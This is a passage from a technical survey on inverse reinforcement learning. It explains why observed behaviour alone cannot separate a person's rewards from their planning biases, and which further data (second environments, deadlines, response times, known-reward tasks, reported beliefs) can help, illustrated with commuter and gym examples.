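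Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if such conversions never add more than c bits. They prove that in a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They also prove that the complexity of any compatible pair (p, R) is within c bits of that of (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. If the commuter actually likes route B best but settles for A, another description of about the same length also fits her behavior. In that description, she most wants to avoid B but plans as if her preferences were reversed.

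Simplicity would mislead the observer only if the reasonable pair, the one that agrees with human judgements about what counts as a mistake, is clearly more complex than the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but these results don't yet show it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them | Proved |
| A helper can't rule out half of the maximum regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
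| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| A pair and its negative are about equally simple | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The degenerate pairs remain among the simplest if running time also counts | Proof sketched, with an extra assumption for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs |
| The reasonable pair is not among the simplest | Conjectured |

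Their case for the conjecture begins with the amount of detail a reasonable pair must contain. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this anchoring bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most prone to it. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. A particular reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever drew the line between wants and mistakes, as well as about the behaviour. Their last argument is that people have long looked for a simple way to draw that line and failed.

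This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture is about its complexity relative to the simplest pair, which may be complex too. The shortest program for human behaviour might represent wants and biases roughly as we do. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer. Under a simplicity prior, even 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely, so the observer could still find the reasonable pair. Every proved claim in the table is consistent with this possibility.

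One reply is that a reasonable pair specifies how large a mistake each action is, which the policy alone doesn't. Unless a short program can compute those mistakes from the policy, the reasonable pair takes more bits to describe than the policy. Nobody has found such a program, but the conjecture remains open because the shortest program for human behaviour hasn't been written down.

In physics, one could similarly replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless. But a physicist who predicts every experiment correctly has most of what people want from physics, while the observer in the theorem already predicts the commuter perfectly and still doesn't know whether to help her change route.

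The choice of programming language also matters. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in a contrived language the program "0" could print the reasonable pair, while every other pair required an enormous program. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because somebody had built that answer into the language. They note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

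Even an ordinary choice of language could determine whether the prior favours a pair or its negative. Suppose one language has a command for "pick the largest" and needs ten more bits to express "pick the smallest", while the reverse is true of another. The same prior could then favour the person who wants B by about 1,000 to 1 in the first language, and the person who wants to avoid B by the same odds in the second.

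Measuring simplicity differently doesn't obviously help. Limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a commuter modelled as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### Wider and narrower families of planners

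Each behavioural model defines a family of planners that the observer is willing to consider. Widening the family can add explanations of the same data but never remove any, because every planner-reward pair that is compatible under the smaller family is also compatible under the larger one. This follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of a compatible pair, and it also holds when policies are random.

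The table shows what an observer with unlimited data could conclude about B's reward minus A's for the commuter who chose A on 74.3% of days, B on 25.2% and C on 0.5%.

| Planners the observer allows | B's reward minus A's |
|---|---|
| Softmax with a uniform default and β = 1 | −1.08 |
| Softmax with a uniform default and any positive β | Any negative number |
| Softmax with any default and any positive β | Any number |
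| Softmax with an 80% default for A, 10% each for B and C, and β = 1 | 1.00 |

Each of the first three families includes the one above it, so the range of possible answers grows. Assigning probabilities to the planners doesn't narrow this range, because all compatible pairs predict the data equally well. The odds between any two pairs therefore remain the same as in the observer's prior.

The family in the last row neither contains the families with a uniform default nor is contained in them. An observer who moves to it from "a uniform default and any positive β" goes from an infinite range of answers to a single number with the opposite sign. Replacing a family, unlike widening it, can therefore shrink the set of compatible rewards. The set shrinks here because of the new assumption about her default, which her choices on this menu can't confirm.

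Chan and colleagues found that some biases make rewards easier to infer, which is consistent with the theorem for the same reason. Their observer knew the bias and so replaced one fully specified planner with another.

Widening the family is still worthwhile when the narrow one is wrong. If the commuter really prefers B, an observer who assumes a uniform default has ruled out the truth. Allowing any default makes the truth possible again, but it also makes every other explanation possible.

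### What a known but inconsistent planner reveals

Even an observer who knows the planner exactly may recover a less useful reward function from one planner than from another. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies planners that weight a reward t steps away by d(t), where d can be any function with d(0) = 1 and values between 0 and 1. Exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ, is the only kind that never makes people reverse their plans merely because time has passed.

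In their example, the rewards are −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit one step after that. The person discounts hyperbolically, with d(t) = 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A resolute planner exercises anyway, a naive planner joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated planner foresees this and doesn't join.

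Skalse and Abate make each planner noisy by applying a softmax to its Q-values. With β = 1, the naive planner values joining at 1 and joins 73% of the time, while the sophisticated planner values it at −1 and joins 27% of the time. Once they have joined, both exercise 27% of the time.

The theorems concern episodic environments, which always end within some fixed number of steps. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by naive potential shaping if some function Φ of the state satisfies

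Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for every state and action, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the naive Q-values. Sophisticated potential shaping has the same definition with sophisticated Q-values. Skalse and Abate prove that:

- For any R₁ and any Φ, there is a reward function that differs from R₁ by naive potential shaping with Φ, and one that differs from it by sophisticated potential shaping with Φ.
- The noisy naive policy determines the reward function up to naive potential shaping, and the noisy sophisticated policy determines it up to sophisticated potential shaping. Two reward functions thus produce the same policy if and only if they differ in that way.

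As with ordinary potential shaping, the observer cannot determine one number for each state. Ordinary shaping does not change the advice of a helper who discounts as the person does, but the new kinds can. The second row below is an illustration added to the gym example. Going home without joining is worth 0 in both rows.

| Reward function | Joining | Exercising | Leaving the gym without exercising | Later benefit |
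|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 |
| Alternative | 14 | −46 | −30 | 30 |

The noisy naive planner joins 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time under both the original and the alternative rewards. A helper who doesn't discount would value joining and exercising at 13 under the original rewards and −2 under the alternative, so the helper should recommend the gym in the first case and staying at home in the second.

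Two further theorems show how general the problem is. Let f and g each be any of the three noisy planners, with discount functions d₁ and d₂ and any positive values of β. Let |S| be the number of states.

- Unless d₁(t) = d₂(t) for all t ≤ |S| − 1, there is an episodic transition function such that, for any R₁, some R₂ gives the same policy as R₁ under f but a different policy under g. Moreover, unless d(t) = α · γᵗ for some α and γ in [0, 1] and all t ≤ |S| − 1, for any R₁ some R₂ gives the same policy under f but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. (The paper prints d without a subscript in this second part, but the sense requires d₁.)
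- Take any episodic transition function in which, in at least one state, the choice of action affects the probability of moving to some non-final state. Unless d₁(1)/d₁(0) = d₂(1)/d₂(0), for any R₁ some R₂ gives the same policy under f but a different policy under g. Unless d₁(1)/d₁(0) = γ, for any R₁ some R₂ gives the same policy under f but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ.

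In the gym example, d₁(1)/d₁(0) is ½. A helper who discounts exponentially with γ = ½ gives each plan the same value under both rows of the table, so this ambiguity does no harm. But no exponential helper can match a hyperbolic discounter at every delay, and the theorem about |S| − 1 steps guarantees a harmful ambiguity in some other environment.

The theorems prove that a misleading R₂ exists, but not that it is plausible. The alternative rewards describe someone who loves signing up and hates being in the gym whether or not she exercises. If the observer knows that joining has a reward of −1 and that going home has a reward of 0 from either place, the observer can infer from the same choices that the other two rewards are −16 and 30. The observer also has to know which kind of planner she is. An observer who knows the rewards inside the gym but mistakes the naive planner for a sophisticated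 one will infer that joining has a reward of 1 instead of −1. Skalse and Abate leave open which of the three planners describes people best, and they have no exact characterisation for the resolute planner, whose choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

### Do absurd planners deserve equal standing?

Few people would accept that the commuter hates A and takes it every day because she is minimising her reward. Under the theorem, that explanation is as admissible as any other because every function from rewards to policies counts as a planner. An observer could exclude the anti-greedy and indifferent planners by requiring that people become more likely to choose an option when its reward rises and nothing else changes.

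It still doesn't let us infer the rewards, though, because a softmax with an arbitrary default obeys the rule and can fit the commuter's choices whatever the rewards are. The conclusion that behaviour alone can't determine reward therefore doesn't depend on absurd planners. Absurd planners make the proof short, and they matter more to the argument about simplicity, which requires alternatives that take few bits to describe.

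Another objection is that we can learn about people in ways other than watching what they do. The theorem concerns knowledge of the full map from situations to actions, which a follow-up post by Armstrong, also titled *Learning human preferences*, calls black-box knowledge. Two agents with the same policy could work differently inside.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent Bob has been playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged it by his behaviour. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If she wants the money and we could read her decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance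 is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it would estimate the chance from his behaviour and call when it is below a half.

Seeing the agent's internal procedure would settle the matter only if we knew what its parts represented. In a program, a variable named "chance of winning" might represent exactly that, but the parts of a brain have no labels. A brain might also have no part that corresponds to preferences, and then somebody would have to decide what counts as a preference, even with a complete wiring diagram. Internal evidence can rule out explanations that behaviour can't, but the observer still needs an assumption to connect the mechanism to what the person wants.

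### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity. The blog post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that can distinguish between planner–reward pairs that generate the same policy. The convention that β is positive is a small normative assumption, while action-level Boltzmann noise as a whole is a very strong one.

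A more modest assumption is that people are often right when they say they regret something. If the commuter says each evening that she should have taken B, this assumption favours the explanation that she prefers B but settles too early. Without it, her saying so is just another action, which a greedy agent would also take if it were rewarded for doing so.

The *Normative assumptions* post about regret describes the limits of this approach. People sometimes express regret out of politeness, so the assumption needs a description of when it applies. If that description is complicated, the observer must again tell biases from values case by case. A helper that relied on regret alone might also just try to minimise regret. One could ask people when their regret is genuine, but would then have to assume that their answers are correct.

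We don't yet know how many such assumptions an observer would need. Armstrong (2020) says in *Learning human preferences* that the theorem is relevant but doesn't imply that we can't know anything. In his optimistic scenario, an algorithm can learn roughly what a preference is from a few labelled examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias". It can then use psychology papers and novels as evidence about people, not just as more behaviour to predict.

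In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. He argues that the anchoring bias is formally very close to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. An algorithm would then keep making errors wherever nobody had supplied a label. More text wouldn't help, because people write for readers who already know how to tell a preference from a mistake. Armstrong doesn't say which scenario is more likely, and his post contains no experiment that could show which is.

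Much of the field still assumes that the agent is rational, and the theorem shows that the inferred reward depends on that assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods from economics and computer science, describes their common goal as inferring the reward function that presumably governs the behaviour of rational experts. It also remarks that people can't be perfectly rational if the game-playing program AlphaZero beats all of them.

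Schwarzer and colleagues accept the theorem. They train a model on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour without inferring the planner first. Such examples can rule out the indifferent planner, since people visibly change what they do when the rewards change. But the examples can't rule out a planner that behaves sensibly in them and perversely everywhere else. Somebody also has to supply the known rewards. An experimenter who tells a volunteer that each soup earns 20 points knows what the game rewards, but has to assume that the volunteer wants the points.

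## Which observations can separate reward from rationality?

Once an observer has settled on a family of planners, new kinds of data can rule out explanations that fit all the earlier data. The observer might watch the commuter in another town, time her decisions, or find out what she knew when she chose. Each method works by changing one thing and fails if something else changes too.

### A second town or a second discount factor

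Under the maximum causal entropy model, the commuter takes an action with probability exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), where V(s) is the soft value of the state. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) · log π(a | s). The Q-value is also the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, so

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

Her choices reveal π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any choice of V in each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the observer needs 40 rewards, but the four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only 30 independent facts. That leaves 10 numbers free, one for each state, and potential shaping uses this freedom.

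Now suppose the observer also watches somebody with the same rewards and the same β, but with a different discount factor or in a town where the same actions lead to different places. The formula must give the same R for both people. Setting the two versions equal gives

(1/β) · log(π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)) = V₂(s) − γ₂ · E₂[V₂(s′)] − V₁(s) + γ₁ · E₁[V₁(s′)].

Each action in each state gives one such equation, so the example has 40 equations for 20 unknown values. If the two situations differ enough, the equations determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which never affects behaviour.

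The footbridge example shows how this works. Route C is worth 1, and β is 1. The table compares the original rewards with the shaped ones, which a patient commuter's choices couldn't tell apart. (Calculations about the commuter in this section are illustrations.)

| Rewards | Heads for the bridge, no discounting | Heads for the bridge, discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge 0, then A 4 or B 5 | 98.7% | 84% |
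| Bridge 3, then A 1 or B 2 | 98.7% | 96% |

A patient commuter doesn't care whether she gets 3 units of reward at the bridge or at the end of the walk. An impatient commuter prefers to get the reward at the bridge, so her choices show where it is.

### When two situations differ enough

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates, in terms of shaping, the condition that Cao and colleagues' theorem places on the two environments. The observer can't identify the rewards if shaping them with some potential in the first environment would change them in the same way as shaping them with another potential in the second.

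That is hard to check by hand, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can run. They put the coefficients of the equations above into a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states and two people, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35 every time, as required. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when only the randomness of movement differed and when only the discount factor did.

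When only the discount factor differs and each move has only one possible outcome, the condition holds, and the rewards are identifiable, if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if there is some place from which she can choose to go to either. In the footbridge example, the bridge and work are linked because she can head for either from home. But no move leads home, so home isn't linked to anything, and we still can't tell whether she likes going to work at all.

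The weather creates a similar gap. Suppose it affects which routes are pleasant, but she can't affect the weather. Her choice of route then can't show how much she likes sunshine itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state changes independently of everything else, including people's actions, observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the full reward function.

An observer who cannot identify an agent's reward may still be able to predict what the agent would do in a different environment. Rolland and colleagues studied a grid of 400 states in which a random wind pushes the walker. Observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to find the best policy for any other wind pattern, although the rewards remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, they identified the reward function exactly by requiring it to be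 a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and investment.

Even when the rank is right, two situations can be too similar to help in practice. If the second commuter's discount factor were 0.99 instead of 0.5, she would head for the bridge on 98.61% of days under the original rewards and 98.65% under the shaped ones. The observer would need more than 300,000 mornings for the gap to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that errors in the estimated policies can make the solution unstable.

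### What a second environment leaves open

Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows β, and Rolland and colleagues give every expert the same β. If the observer doesn't know β, more towns can determine the relative sizes of the rewards but not their scale. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus fix the scale by setting the noise level to 1. They also treat the discount factor as known, because identifying it requires further assumptions or data.

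If β differs between the two people, an observer who assumes β = 1 for both may notice that no single pair of rewards fits both people's choices. At the footbridge, a commuter with β = 1 chooses B over A 73% of the time, while one with β = 0.5 and the same rewards does so 62% of the time. But the observer can't tell from these choices whether the commuters differ in carelessness or tastes.

A default policy causes a problem that is harder to notice. It acts like a bonus for each action, and if she has the same default in both towns, the bonus is the same in both. The equations then have a solution, but that solution is her reward plus the bonus. A second environment can therefore rule out potential shaping without distinguishing her habits from her preferences.

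In many applications, the observer wants to predict behaviour in the second environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of Denmark, which has long had a high tax on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data couldn't show what a cut would do. The economists estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They concluded that a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. When the tax has varied so little, such predictions depend heavily on the assumed model of choice.

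Observing one person in one town may be enough if she faces a deadline. With one step left, her choices depend only on immediate rewards and the final reward. With two steps left, they also depend on where each action takes her. Comparing the two separates present from future reward, much as a second discount factor does. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the rewards up to a constant if they don't change over time, the observer knows the final reward, and she can reach enough different places before the deadline. The last condition holds, for example, if each move has only one possible outcome, she can stay where she starts, and she has at least one more step than she needs to reach the furthest state. The observer needs to see many episodes to estimate how her choices change as the deadline approaches.

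An observer who only wants to compare policies in the agent's current town doesn't need a second environment. Setting V to zero everywhere in the formula for R leaves the logarithm of her policy. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using this logarithm as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, in units where β is 1. They also derive confidence intervals for these differences, and for what she would gain or lose if some of her options disappeared and she planned again. These results still assume that she chooses by a softmax.

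### How long she takes to choose

A person who finds two options almost equally good tends to hesitate, so a slow choice suggests a small gap in value. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) use this to infer preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

Choice frequencies alone can't separate reward from rationality. Suppose the commuter takes B on 73% of days. This would usually be read as a preference for B, even if B is better for her by 1 on those days and A is better by 5 on the other 27%, which makes A better on average by about 0.6. Her response times would reveal this, because larger gaps produce quicker decisions, so her quickest decisions would all be for A.

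Their main theorem turns this into a test. Choose any time limit and count how often she picks each option within it. If B is at least as frequent as A for every possible limit, then B is worth at least as much to her on average. To see why, let x be the gap in B's favour on a given day. Its average is

E[x] = ∫ (P(x > z) − P(x < −z)) dz, for z from 0 to infinity.

If she always decides faster when the gap is larger, the choices she makes within a time limit are exactly those in which the gap exceeds some z. The test therefore checks that the expression inside the integral is never negative. The observer needs to know that her response time falls as the gap grows, and that it falls in the same way whichever option is ahead, but not how quickly it falls.

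With stronger assumptions, response times can also separate carelessness from weak preferences. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The evidence drifts at a rate u, the gap in value, and random noise pushes it around. If the boundaries are at a and −a and the noise has size 1, she chooses the better option with probability

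1 / (1 + exp(−2au)),

which is a softmax with β = 2a. Her average decision time is (a/u) · tanh(au), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1.

| Gap in value, u | Boundary, a | Size of noise | Chooses the better route | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |

The commuter in the top row cares a lot and decides hastily, while the one in the middle row cares half as much and decides more carefully. They make the same choices, but the careful one takes four times as long, so an observer who records decision times can tell them apart. The observer must assume that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, because the person in the bottom row, who has noisier evidence and a larger gap in value, matches the middle row in both choices and average time. The scale of the rewards is therefore set by an assumption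 about the noise in the evidence instead of one about β.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, apply a version of this model to preference learning, in which people compare pairs of options. They find that response times help most when preferences are strong. A person with a = 2 chooses the better option more than 99.9% of the time whether the gap is 2 or 3, so her choices barely distinguish the two gaps, but her average response time falls from 1.0 to 0.67. In simulations based on three real datasets, their system learned preferences faster from choices and response times together than from choices alone.

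People can also choose quickly without having a strong preference. A commuter who takes A out of habit may hardly think about it, and an observer using either method would infer from her speed that she strongly prefers A. A shopper who notices only one pack of peanuts also decides quickly. Response times are therefore most useful when a person is shown two unfamiliar options and considers both. The observer also has to subtract the time she spends reading the options and pressing a button.

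### Tasks in which the observer knows the reward

A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work, or he may have wanted to finish late. If an observer has seen him misjudge other projects that he clearly wanted to finish on time, the first explanation becomes more likely.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses the student as an example and tests whether a neural network can learn biases in this way. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its structure is based on the repeated Bellman updates of a perfect planner, but training can alter the updates to fit a biased planner.

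One method trains the network on 7,000 simulated grids with known rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and, for 1,000 new grids, adjusts the rewards until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour. The other method uses no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together. This assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

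The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five agents with one bias each, such as short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence, all with and without Boltzmann noise. An optimal planner then acted on the inferred rewards, and the table shows what fraction of the maximum reward it earned.

| Observer's model of the planner | All demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator only |
|---|---|---|
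| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network trained to imitate Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network that learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network that started near optimal and learned with the rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| As above, but without the near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% |

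Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Without known rewards or a near-optimal planner to start from, the method earned almost no reward. This failure is expected given the impossibility result, since a planner that minimises reward fits the data as well as one that maximises it.

Shah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the errors of approximate planning outweigh the benefits of learning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation scored 98.1% and the networks scored less than 90%. But across all demonstrators, the exact calculation averaged only 71.9%, well below both learned planners. Exact planning works better than learning when the observer already has nearly the right model of the demonstrator, and much worse when the observer doesn't.

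Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas. The student's record with papers may be a poor guide to how he plans a holiday. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on people, since all of these demonstrators were simulated and the networks were trained on thousands of their policies.

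### What the person knew or believed

A commuter who avoids a shortcut where she could be fined may mind the fine a lot or think that inspectors are common. Under either kind of softmax, her choices depend on how much she minds the fine multiplied by the probability she gives it, so an observer can't separate the two from her choices alone. If she says that she expects a fine on 2% of days, the observer can divide the product by 2% to recover how much she minds the fine. This requires trusting her report and assuming that she acts on it.

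An observer can sometimes infer what a person knew without asking her, by using state-dependent choice data, which record both what she chose and facts she may not have known at the time. For example, the commuter chooses between a train and a bus that is fast on 70% of days. She takes the bus on 96% of its fast days and 64% of its slow ones. The bus is fast on 78% of the days she takes it, and would have been fast on only 22% of the days she takes the train.

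Suppose a fast bus is worth 1 to her and a slow one 0. The bus is worth 0.78 on average on days she takes it and 0.22 on days she takes the train. If the train were worth more than 0.78, she would do better to take it every day. If it were worth less than 0.22, she would do better to always take the bus. The train must therefore be worth between 0.22 and 0.78, and its true value in the example was 0.5. This reasoning assumes that she knows roughly how often the bus is fast and makes good use of what she learns, but it doesn't require a value for β or for the cost of attention.

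More detailed records can also separate private reasons from random choice, which look identical in the kind of record that Kang considers. Suppose the observer adds the weather to the record and finds that the commuter took A on every rainy day and on no other. Her walks along A, 27% of the total, no longer look like mistakes, and closing A would probably harm her. The observer still doesn't know whether rain changes what she wants or how well she chooses.

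Recent work that combines inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, the economists' version of the problem, usually assumes what people believe. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes people as maximising expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions. In van der Laan and colleagues' model, the agent's beliefs are the true transition probabilities, which the observer estimates from the data. If the commuter misjudges how common inspectors are, this method will give a wrong estimate of how much she minds the fine. A longer record makes the estimated probabilities more accurate but does not correct her beliefs, so the error remains.

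Observing rewards doesn't fully reveal beliefs either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that always takes the action it believes is best. The observer sees the agent's rewards, and the agent correctly predicts the effect of every action in its current environment.

In their example, an artificial agent chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In the data, 40% of patients have improved blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them. The observer wants to know which treatment the agent would choose if everyone took a second drug that improved their blood pressure. The 40% contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage in overall success rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure improves, so they could raise or lower that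 advantage by up to 0.6. The agent may therefore believe treatment 1 is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4, and either belief is consistent with its past behavior.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a choice in the new environment. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. In the example, the gap would narrow if blood pressure had improved naturally in more patients, and it would close if it had improved naturally in all of them.

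### Matching the data to the confusion

The table lists what each kind of observation can separate and what the observer has to assume. It includes the changes in menu, planning difficulty and stakes from earlier sections, as well as observing many people to learn about habits.

| Kind of data | What it can separate | What the observer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A second environment or discount factor | Reward now from reward later | Rewards and β are the same in both; the observer knows the discount factors and the person's beliefs about where actions lead; any default is known |
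| A deadline | Reward now from reward later | Rewards don't change over time; the person plans all the way to the deadline; the observer knows the final reward |
| Response times | A weak preference from a careless choice | Larger gaps in value always mean faster choices; habits don't cause quick ones; for the scale of rewards, evidence is equally noisy for everyone |
| Tasks with known rewards | A preference from a bias in planning | The person plans in the same way in both sets of tasks and wants the stated rewards |
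| Reported beliefs | Disliking an outcome from expecting it often | Reports are accurate and guide the person's choices |
| Choices recorded alongside facts she may not have known | A preference from a lack of information | She knows how common each situation is and uses what she learns well |
| Changed menus | A disliked option from one with many near-duplicates | The value of an option doesn't depend on the rest of the menu |
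| Changed planning difficulty | Not wanting a prize from not finding it | The person searches in the same way, with the same budget, each time |
| Changed stakes | A default from a preference | The default and the penalty for leaving it stay the same; the observer knows how much the stakes changed |
| Many agents | A preference from one person's accidental habit | Everyone has the same rewards, and the observer knows how common each habit would be without them |
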